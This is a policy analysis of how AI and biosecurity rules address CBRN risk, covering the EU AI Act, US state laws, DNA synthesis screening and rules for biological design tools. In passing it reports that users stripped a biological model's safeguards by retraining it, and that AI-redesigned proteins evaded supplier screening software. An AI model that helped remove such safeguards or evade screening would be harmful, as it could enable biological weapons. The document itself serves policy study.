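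The European Commission promised AI legislation in a 2020 white paper, and this strategy led to the AI Act. The part of the Act that matters for CBRN risk is its duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, did not include these duties, and EU lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out the ten commitments in its safety and security chapter. CSET explains that signatories must always assess four risks, of which CBRN is one. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company preparing to release a chatbot would go through these steps:

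1. The company writes a framework for managing systemic risks and notifies the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. It puts CBRN on its list of risks, even if it thinks the model is harmless, and describes scenarios. One might be a novice who uses the chatbot to produce a live virus.
3. It tests the model, gathers other evidence and estimates the risk in each scenario.
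4. It compares the estimate with criteria it has specified for acceptable risk and decides whether to go ahead.
5. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, such as removing some training data or blocking some answers, and repeats the analysis. It must also secure the model against theft.
6. Before release in the EU, it sends the AI Office a report on the model, the risks and the safeguards.
7. After release, it monitors the model, keeps the report up to date and tells the AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay.

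The weak point is step 4, because the company specifies its own criteria. Two companies with the same test results could make different decisions while both following their own frameworks. However, under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to use the best available methods unless a simpler one can rule out the risk. This makes it harder for a company to justify a weak test when a competitor is running a good one.

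A company that refuses to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the AI Act and show the AI Office that it complies by other means. The Future of Life Institute notes that signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

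Unlike CAISI, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access to a model sold in Europe. The EU duty is at level 4 and would reach level 5 if the AI Office checked a developer's CBRN tests in practice and acted on what it found.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, requires developers of AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The National Assembly wrote the act by merging 19 bills, so these duties came mainly from lawmakers.

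The Korean act does not single out CBRN weapons. It lists the safe operation of nuclear facilities among the uses of AI that need extra care, but this provision concerns AI systems that help run a reactor. A developer could assess its model for fraud and privacy violations, leave out biology, and argue that it had complied. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. For a company that can afford a training run of that size, damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

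China's binding Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues find that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing models for unexpected abilities. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

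China's instructions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons data are in TC260's safety frameworks, which are guidance. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council promised AI laws and a safety assessment system by 2025. The 2023 measures partly fulfil that promise, but a developer that trained a model on sensitive chemical weapons data would go against the guidance, not the measures' main provisions.

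### California, New York and Illinois

Without legislation from Congress, US states passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act explicitly includes CBRN weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help in creating or releasing such a weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

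California requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law holds each company to its own framework and does not set a safety standard for the models, so a company could comply by following a weak framework or be fined for failing to follow a strong one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

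New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

| Law | Duties apply from | Compute threshold | CBRN weapons in the text | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | 10²⁵ | All four, in the recitals | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026 | 10²⁶ | None | 30 million won |
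| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act | January 2026 | 10²⁶ | All four | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10²⁶ | All four | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The US state laws that impose duties on AI developers over CBRN risk were not promised in any national strategy. In its Action Plan, which is the US national strategy, the Trump administration discouraged such laws by telling agencies to limit AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules.

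Congress could still override these laws and the one in Illinois. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her new version would displace only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one, and would expand the reporting of safety incidents. The Democrats won majorities in both houses that month, which improves the bill's chances, but Trump could veto it.

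### Cost, open weights and ageing thresholds

The usual objection to these duties is that they cost money and burden small developers most. How serious this is depends on the training-compute threshold at which the duties apply. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A company that can afford that can also afford to hire biologists and chemists and run a few months of tests.

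A training run of 10²³ operations would cost about $140,000, so a serious laboratory study of uplift might cost more than the training. A university group could reasonably keep its training just below the threshold. This is a good argument against applying the EU's full procedure to every biological model, but a weak one against Biden's duty, which required only a report. Some other provisions already allow for a developer's size. California's main duties depend on revenue, and smaller companies that sign the EU Code can give less detail in their model reports.

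Open-weight models are a harder problem because users can remove the safeguards cheaply by training the model further. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken the safeguards by accident, and that licences are difficult to enforce. Meta's licence banned military use, but people linked to the Chinese military allegedly used its models.

Developers of open-weight models can still have duties before release. The EU Code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards and documentation then, since they will have trouble monitoring misuse later. Under the AI Act, open-source developers are exempt from some paperwork unless their model has systemic risk. Neither measure helps much if the model is already capable of harm and its safeguards are easy to remove. The remaining option is to forbid its release. In 2024 NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, considered models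 far weaker than today's and found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, but it advised the government to keep the option.

A ban in one country would also be easy to get around. Özcan and colleagues write that one company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. RAND (2026) includes safeguards for open-source models among nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, and warns that several of the nine lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

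Open models also weaken one of the EU Code's safeguards. Signatories do not have to secure a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it will cover increasingly capable closed models as open models improve.

Thresholds also go out of date. If better methods let developers reach the same ability each year with a third of the computation needed the year before, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU threshold. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it use more computation on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. As chips get cheaper, more developers will cross a fixed threshold with models far less capable than the most advanced ones.

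Raman and colleagues describe computation as a first filter for models that need a closer look, and regard even measured capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. They argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", with a margin of safety. A regulator can defend a compute threshold on those terms if someone can change it. The European Commission can revise the EU figure without new legislation, and can classify a model below it as having systemic risk. President Biden gave the Commerce Department similar freedom to update the US figures.

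A lower compute threshold would not by itself solve the problem for biological models. Commerce would have had to cut its threshold to about 10²² operations to include the first Evo. Training at that scale costs about $14,000 on the same assumptions, and Commerce would then have received reports on many harmless models. It could also have asked those developers whether their training data included viruses that infect people, which would take little effort to answer.

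## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A genome designed with an AI model is only text until someone makes the DNA. Biologists usually order DNA from a company that synthesizes it, so the company can check the sequence and the customer before any dangerous material exists. Biden asked for a framework for these checks in his 2023 AI order, and in November 2026 the Trump administration adopted a policy that will restrict federally funded biologists to certified suppliers. Of the CBRN tasks in the AI orders, DNA screening has come closest to a working control on physical material.

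The idea of screening DNA purchases is much older than the executive orders on it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how scientists at Stony Brook, New York, made a live poliovirus in 2002 from published sequence data and purchased DNA. Several DNA companies soon began screening orders voluntarily, but others did not. In June 2006, a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London. That December, a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and a rule that federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that meet them. A president first ordered such a rule nearly 17 years later, in an executive order on AI.

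### How a supplier checks an order

A customer submits a sequence online with a name, an institution and a delivery address. The supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of known genes. It moves a window of fixed length, for example 200 letters (nucleotides), along the sequence so that it does not miss a dangerous stretch inside a long harmless one.

The software also translates the order into protein, because different DNA sequences can code for the same protein. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and each of the two strands can be read from three starting points, so every order has six possible translations to check.

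For each stretch, the software finds the most similar sequence in the database, called the best match. In the system that US suppliers have generally used, a stretch is a sequence of concern if its best match is to a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless the identical stretch also occurs in an unregulated organism, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains.

Suppose a university laboratory orders 720 letters of DNA that code for a fluorescent jellyfish protein, which biologists use to make cells glow. The software checks all 521 overlapping 200-letter stretches (720 − 200 + 1), and each matches the jellyfish gene or a laboratory version of it. The supplier confirms the customer's identity, checks the name against government lists and finds nothing odd. It then makes the DNA, ships it and files a record, probably without any employee looking at the sequence.

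If a small vaccine company orders the gene for a surface protein of a regulated virus, the software flags the order and a specialist on the supplier's staff reviews it. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the specialist can accept the order, accept it subject to further checks on the customer, or reject it. In this case, the supplier asks what the DNA is for and who will use it. Warning signs include an unclear identity, a project that does not fit the customer's job, and unusual payment or shipping arrangements. A scientist with no institution or publications can offer references.

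The supplier makes the gene if the answers are satisfactory. Otherwise it refuses the order, and US guidance advises it to contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. Either way, consortium members keep the screening record for at least eight years. The US health department (HHS) chose the same period in its first guidance because prosecutors have eight years to bring charges for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

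The vaccine company's order costs the supplier far more to screen than the order for the jellyfish gene, because a skilled person has to investigate it. If a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from a would-be attacker, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, staff must investigate about 1,000 harmless orders to find the attacker's. The price of DNA has also fallen, so suppliers have less revenue to pay for this work.

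In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing human review with an automatic check of orders against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. Their method was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive. They withdrew it within months, after critics said it was weaker than the screening many firms already did.

Free software has since made screening cheaper. SecureDNA, which began at MIT, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, so customers' designs stay private and nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science also offers a free, open-source screening tool.

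### From voluntary guidance to a funding condition

HHS issued its first guidance for DNA suppliers in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary, covered only double-stranded DNA and used a 200-letter screening window, a length the department agreed was arbitrary. Suppliers asked for an official database of dangerous sequences, but HHS declined because nobody could yet compile one by objective criteria.

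The department replaced this guidance in October 2023. The new version added RNA and single-stranded DNA and shortened the window to 50 letters. It also asked makers of benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory, to verify buyers and check sequences before synthesis, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office (ASPR).

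Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the screening framework he had asked for on 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline, and revised it in September. Recipients of federal life sciences money would have to buy any synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework. Those suppliers had to screen orders and report suspicious ones, verify that anyone buying a sequence of concern or a benchtop machine had a legitimate use for it, and keep records for at least three years. OSTP counted cloud labs and contract research companies as suppliers.

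In the April version, OSTP treated any sequence unique to a regulated organism as a concern. After comments from scientists and industry, it moved in September towards screening by function, so that suppliers would look for genes known to make an organism harmful or a toxin poisonous. A dangerous bacterium also has many ordinary genes, such as those for feeding and dividing, and flagging all of them would waste reviewers' time.

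According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), OSTP let suppliers keep the 200-letter window until 13 October 2026 to give them time to adapt. After that, they would have to use a 50-letter window, look for short pieces that a customer could join into something dangerous, and try to catch harmful genes from organisms that are not on any government list.

A shorter window catches smaller fragments but raises more false alarms. The cause is presumably shared ancestry, because a harmless organism is more likely to nearly match a dangerous relative over some stretch of 50 letters than over one of 200. Chance is not the main cause, since there are about 10³⁰ (4⁵⁰) possible sequences of 50 letters.

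The framework's main weakness was that suppliers attested to their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' three-sentence *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* states that the company complies. Epstein and colleagues report that when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, NIST had not produced its technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security had not produced its method for stress-testing suppliers.

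### Whether anyone enforced the 2024 framework

The funding condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, three months after the order behind the framework was revoked. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the revocation had already called the framework's standing into question.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the start date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the screening framework. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that Trump wanted enforcement mechanisms added. According to Mehta and Hopkins, he also wanted officials to consider requirements for buyers without federal money. The order also led to a July 2026 policy on high-risk experiments.

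Accounts conflict on what this did to the 2024 framework. Epstein and colleagues write that the May order cancelled the funding requirements, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the administration "nixed" the framework. But Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still treated it as in force on 2 October 2026. He warned that suppliers would face the tighter standard on 13 October without the guidance the government had promised.

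The notice HHS posted is closer to Ram's reading. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* states that federal agencies "will revise or replace" the framework and that the notice will be updated once the new one is available. It does not say that the old one has ended. However, an agency would be unlikely to punish a university for breaking a rule that the president had ordered it to rewrite, and it is unclear whether any agency ever imposed such a punishment.

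The 2024 framework therefore reached level 3 on the implementation scale. The case for rating it level 4, a duty in force, depends mostly on those nine days in spring 2025. The White House replaced the whole framework only 23 days after the tighter screening standard was due to start.

On 23 July 2025, eleven days before OSTP's deadline, the administration's AI Action Plan called for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. OSTP still missed the deadline by 15 months. Mehta and Hopkins note that staff and budget cuts stalled important biosecurity work at HHS, but they do not attribute OSTP's delay to the cuts.

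### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". This requirement is narrower than the rule proposed in the Action Plan, which would have covered all federally funded science.

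| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Condition of federal life sciences funding | The same condition, with penalties |
| Material | Double-stranded DNA | DNA and RNA | DNA and RNA |
| Benchtop machines | Not covered | Makers check sales | Makers check sales, and machines block unauthorised jobs |
| Shortest stretch checked | 200 letters | 200 letters, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 letters |
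| Evidence of compliance | None | The supplier's own statement | Certification, NIST tests |
| Records | 8 years | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |

The largest change is that someone other than the supplier will check the screening. A supplier must pass every order of 50 or more letters through a screener, meaning a software system or service that NIST has verified. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and send test orders to see what screeners and suppliers catch. Suppliers will then have the official list that HHS declined to provide in 2010.

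The policy also requires suppliers to report concerns that they cannot resolve, and verified screeners to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If "flagged" means every match, the FBI would receive a report of the vaccine company's order even after the supplier had accepted the company's explanation. The effect of these requirements therefore depends heavily on reporting procedures that NIST has yet to write. The Action Plan also called for suppliers to share data with one another about suspicious customers, which reporting to the FBI does not achieve by itself.

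A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. This closes a gap in the 2024 framework, under which a machine's maker checked the buyer at the time of sale but had much less control over what the buyer made later. NIST will set conditions for limited use without an internet connection.

Penalties apply to funding recipients. The government will tie compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so administrators have a strong reason to block purchases from uncertified companies.

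The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. On that schedule, the policy will take full effect in October 2027. It is at level 3 until agencies apply the duty, and would reach level 5 once NIST had tested suppliers and agencies had acted on the failures.

How much AI policy contributed to this is debatable. The White House issued NSTM-6 under the biological research order, not an AI order, and the board that first proposed a purchasing rule was concerned with synthetic viruses. But a president first ordered such a rule in an AI order, and the Trump administration repeated the demand in its AI plan. The Congressional Research Service notes that the new policy takes account of AI's growing role in biology, yet gives responsibilities to suppliers and their customers, not necessarily to the developers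 of AI models.

### How well screening works

Screening can fail because a supplier does not use it, or because the software misses a dangerous sequence. AI makes the second failure more likely. Comparing orders with a database of known sequences works when a threat resembles one of them, but a biological design tool might produce a protein that acts like a known toxin and has a sequence unlike it. NIST has warned that current screening tools may be unable to detect new AI-designed sequences of concern, according to the Congressional Research Service.

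In a study published in Science in October 2025, researchers tested whether AI-redesigned protein sequences could pass DNA suppliers' screening software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that some did in computer tests. Screening companies released fixes before the study was published. The researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, and a redesigned protein may not work.

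The result is evidence of a real weakness that companies could reduce quickly once told about it, though an attacker would not tell them.

Screening by function is the obvious but difficult remedy. In 2010, the National Academies judged it impossible to predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Models trained on biological data have improved since then. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* describes a start-up, Radical Numerics, that says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Such a model could suit offline benchtop machines if independent tests support the company's claim.

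NIST's tests will therefore matter more than the length of the window. Mehta and Hopkins warn that without validated ways to measure what a screening tool detects, a mandate could become a compliance exercise with little security value. They think reliable methods are now emerging. The tests will also need regular updates, because screening software that detects this year's designs may miss next year's.

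*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), published by a funder of biosecurity work, sets targets for the whole industry. The targets include having more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers by 2030, and having 90% of suppliers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

Even if the industry met these targets, screening would leave a large gap. If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, a supplier chosen at random would stop it 72% of the time. If the buyer could keep trying after each refusal, the chance that five suppliers would all stop the order would be only 19% (0.72⁵). Reporting the first refusal to the FBI could prevent further attempts. Monrad and colleagues also want governments and companies to limit what they disclose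 so that a bad actor cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

### Buyers, orders and machines that the US policy misses

The policy does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals that receive no federal life sciences funding. Under the policy, agencies should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism for achieving this. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it easier to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

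The size of this gap depends on who buys DNA. In 2015, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute found that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of US customers for double-stranded DNA, so a funding condition would put strong pressure on suppliers. But Mehta and Hopkins list universities, pharmaceutical companies and contract manufacturers as the main buyers today, and many of the companies may have no federal grants. The people the policy is meant to stop are also unlikely to be buying DNA with federal grants.

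According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that the 50-letter minimum leaves shorter pieces unchecked and that a buyer could spread purchases over several companies. A supplier can compare a customer's orders with earlier ones, as OSTP asked in 2024, but it cannot see what a competitor has sold. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearing house to look for related orders across suppliers. Direct reporting by screening services might eventually do part of that job, particularly if many suppliers use the same few.

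The new controls on benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch, and that the policy applies only in the United States.

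Funding is a more immediate concern. NIST has to write standards, test screeners and maintain the list within the 340 days, but the White House made these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the funding is certain. Esvelt expects much extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. If NIST fell behind, officials would have to delay the purchasing rule or certify suppliers whose screeners nobody had properly tested.

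Some scientists think screening gets too much attention. After the 2010 guidance, sceptics argued that a buyer of DNA still needs practical skills that are hard to write down, and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. This is a good argument against relying on screening alone, but a weaker one against screening at all, because screening costs little compared with a vaccine programme and can stop an attack before anyone falls ill.

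### The open letter and the bills in Congress

On 3 June 2026, biologists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published a letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, supported it, as did some members of the gene synthesis consortium. The signatories wanted Congress to cover synthesis equipment as well as orders.

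AI companies have an interest in this request because the main burden would fall on DNA suppliers. More surprisingly, the suppliers support it too. Gammack, whose company sells DNA, explains why in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale, so a competitor that skips screening may win the business. A legal duty to screen would remove that advantage.

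Large firms could also gain from a rule that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge this danger and suggest public NIST standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small suppliers can buy screening instead of building their own systems.

Two bills are before Congress. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. NIST would run a site for testing biosecurity tools, and officials would review the government's scattered biosecurity powers and start to fill the gaps. The House bill, which NTI identifies as H.R. 10197, comes from Republican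 August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan. ChinaTalk describes it as narrower than the Senate bill.

NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Its preferred law would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, whoever the customer is. Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Such a law would close the gap for private buyers, and a later president could not undo it by withdrawing a policy.

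The bills have support from both parties and from much of the industry, but earlier bipartisan bills did not become law. A Democrat and a Republican sponsored a gene synthesis bill in the Senate in July 2023, and members of both parties introduced a House bill on screening standards in 2024 and again in 2025. Mehta and Hopkins blame these failures on congressional dysfunction and disputes over committees' jurisdiction, which can stop even a bipartisan bill.

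States have tried to act in the meantime. California passed a law in 2022 under which its state universities buy from suppliers with safeguards, and legislators in California and New York have introduced bills to require screening. In Maryland, a sponsor withdrew a stricter bill in 2021 after the state's technology council argued that suppliers needed a single federal rule rather than differing state rules. Gammack makes the same argument about California's current bill, though he welcomes the attempt.

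### Screening rules in other countries

Britain has guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders, while the EU and New Zealand have proposed laws. None of these measures appears to have originated in an AI strategy.

| Text | Date | Status | What it would require | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK screening guidance | October 2024 | Published, voluntary | Suppliers and users check sequences and customers | Biosecurity guidance similar to that of the US |
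| New Zealand, Gene Technology Bill | October 2025 | Stalled | A regulator sets up mandatory screening | Reform of the law on genetic modification |
| EU Biotech Act | December 2025 | Proposed, adoption expected in 2027 | All suppliers on the EU market screen orders | Biotechnology policy |

The UK's science and technology department, which also handles AI policy, issued the British guidance. However, the passage on AI and biosecurity in the government's 2023 AI white paper assigned only one task, monitoring the risks. The guidance is stricter in some details than the American framework, which came out the same year. Suppliers should ask repeat customers to update their information every 18 months. Depending on the organism, they must also ask for proof that the customer may legally have the sequence. But Britain has nothing like the US funding condition, so a supplier that ignores the guidance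 risks little beyond its reputation.

The EU proposal goes further than NSTM-6 because it would apply to every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, including those with only private customers. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of annual worldwide revenue. The proposal also covers benchtop machines. If the EU adopts the act on schedule, European suppliers could face a general legal duty to screen orders before American ones. New Zealand's bill would also bind private companies, but it has stalled over a dispute about its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

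China is the largest market without national screening guidance. ChinaTalk estimates that the country has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. Some of the biggest, including BGI and Tsingke, belong to the international consortium and say they screen orders. Smaller suppliers outside the consortium have made no such commitment, and a buyer whom American companies have refused could try them.

Mehta and Hopkins think US rules could reach many of these companies anyway. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and a foreign supplier that wants their business would have to comply. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Their estimate is for a law covering the whole American market, but NSTM-6 covers only purchases by recipients of federal life sciences funding, so a foreign supplier could stay out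 of the scheme and keep its private American customers.

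## Biological design tools, biological data and computational research

DNA suppliers see a design only after it is finished. Governments have far fewer rules for the earlier stage, when scientists collect biological data, train a design tool on it and use the tool to generate sequences. US officials have considered guidance on computer-only research, conditions on research funding and controls on data. So far only the funding conditions amount to a rule, and they mostly don't cover computational work.

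### Why rules for chatbots miss these tools

Rules for frontier developers are generally written for large companies that train enormous models and run them on their own servers. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a very different field. It covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some frontier chatbots. Universities built the vast majority, and most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Even the largest training runs for biology-specific models used about a hundredth of the computation of a frontier run.

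Setting a lower compute threshold for biological models than for other models, as President Biden did in 2023, only partly solves the problem of identifying risky models. Epoch AI thinks that a lack of good data holds biological models back more than a lack of compute. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether compute predicts what a biological tool can do.

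Few developers can monitor users or refuse requests, because only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's survey are available solely through an online service. About 58% come with public code for running them, and 23% with public weights. Roughly one in five is an adapted version of an earlier model, and 58 of those are built on the ESM-2 family of protein models. A duty on the original developer would have little effect on the later versions.

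### How many tools have safeguards

In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov examined more than 360 biological AI models for *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguard, a figure that appears in policy debates. They counted filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals and limits on access as safeguards.

Epoch AI's newer survey puts the share of models with safeguards at 3.2%, but frontier chatbots account for over half of these. Among the other models, the share is 1.4%, or about 17 models. Roughly 11 of the 17 relied on safety techniques applied after training, six filtered the training data, and only one filtered requests or answers.

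These figures may miss some safeguards. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the information from research papers, and its staff manually checked the entries that reported safeguards, so they were more likely to catch a safeguard recorded in error than one that had been missed. A documented safeguard also may not work. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* explains that users of the first Evo model got around its main protection by training it further on the viral data its developers had left out.

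Many of the tools also have no obvious need for safeguards. A model that predicts how well a drug binds to its target is unlikely to help anyone start a pandemic, so the low percentage alone is a poor measure of danger.

The Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced for misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. It rated 13 "Red", the highest level of concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several Red tools have capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. More than 60% of the Red tools are open source, according to Zakaria's *Global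 Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), so at least eight can no longer be withdrawn from circulation.

A Red rating does not mean that anyone has used the tool to make something dangerous. The online post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that a catalogue can record a model's size and openness but not necessarily what it enables. Both CSIS and Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, want CAISI to test the most capable biological tools. Hopkins expects that only a very small number currently pose risks comparable to those of frontier systems, which would make the testing manageable.

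### Guidance on computer-only research

In May 2024, the Biden administration published a policy on dangerous biological research that encouraged, but did not require, universities to oversee "in silico" research (work done entirely on a computer) if it could produce models that directly enable the design of a novel agent or an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Walsh and Gronvall (2025) explain in *Virologist Opinions* that this went further than the government's biosecurity advisory board, which had recommended only that officials keep assessing the risks and benefits.

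Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 then ordered fuller guidance, due by 17 April 2026. The White House does not appear to have issued it. A Congressional Research Service overview of AI and biosecurity, published in November 2026, covers the year's policies on laboratory research and DNA screening but mentions no separate guidance on computational research. President Trump rescinded the memorandum seven weeks after the deadline, so the task seems to have ended at level 2.

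Many tools that could help someone redesign a pathogen's proteins were built to improve medicines or industrial enzymes, and their developers may never have tested them on a pathogen. Guidance would have had to explain how a university committee should decide whether such a tool "directly" enables the design of a dangerous agent.

### The July 2026 research policy

On 20 July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy. It came from Trump's May 2025 order on biological research, not from an AI strategy, and it prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Work with a biological agent meets this definition if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, which include making the agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment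 and weakening a vaccine's protection.

The policy applies if a proposal includes plans to create or modify such an agent, even if the design came from a computer. But it does not prohibit "purely computational" research, including developing models and using them to design novel biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

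Suppose a university team uses an AI model to choose mutations that should help an influenza virus escape vaccine immunity, then asks for a federal grant to make and test the virus. The government must refuse if the result could seriously harm society, because the team is trying to produce one of the seven outcomes.

A second team trains a model to predict which mutations let influenza escape immunity, publishes the predictions and releases the model for anyone to download. The team can keep its federal grant because it has not made a virus. The first team could have used this model. The second team would lose the grant if it did the same work in a laboratory in a listed country, even though the project was only software.

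Work that could have a dangerous result falls between these cases. The scientists and a committee at their university must write a risk-benefit assessment of this work and a plan for avoiding the dangerous result. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

The second example resembles the tools that the Global Risk Index rates Red, so the policy permits some of the most worrying software. Its drafters evidently recognised that knowledge can be dangerous, since they included an "information hazard" in the definition of serious harm to society. But the prohibition applies only if the work also involves a biological agent, so it does not cover a file of predicted mutations.

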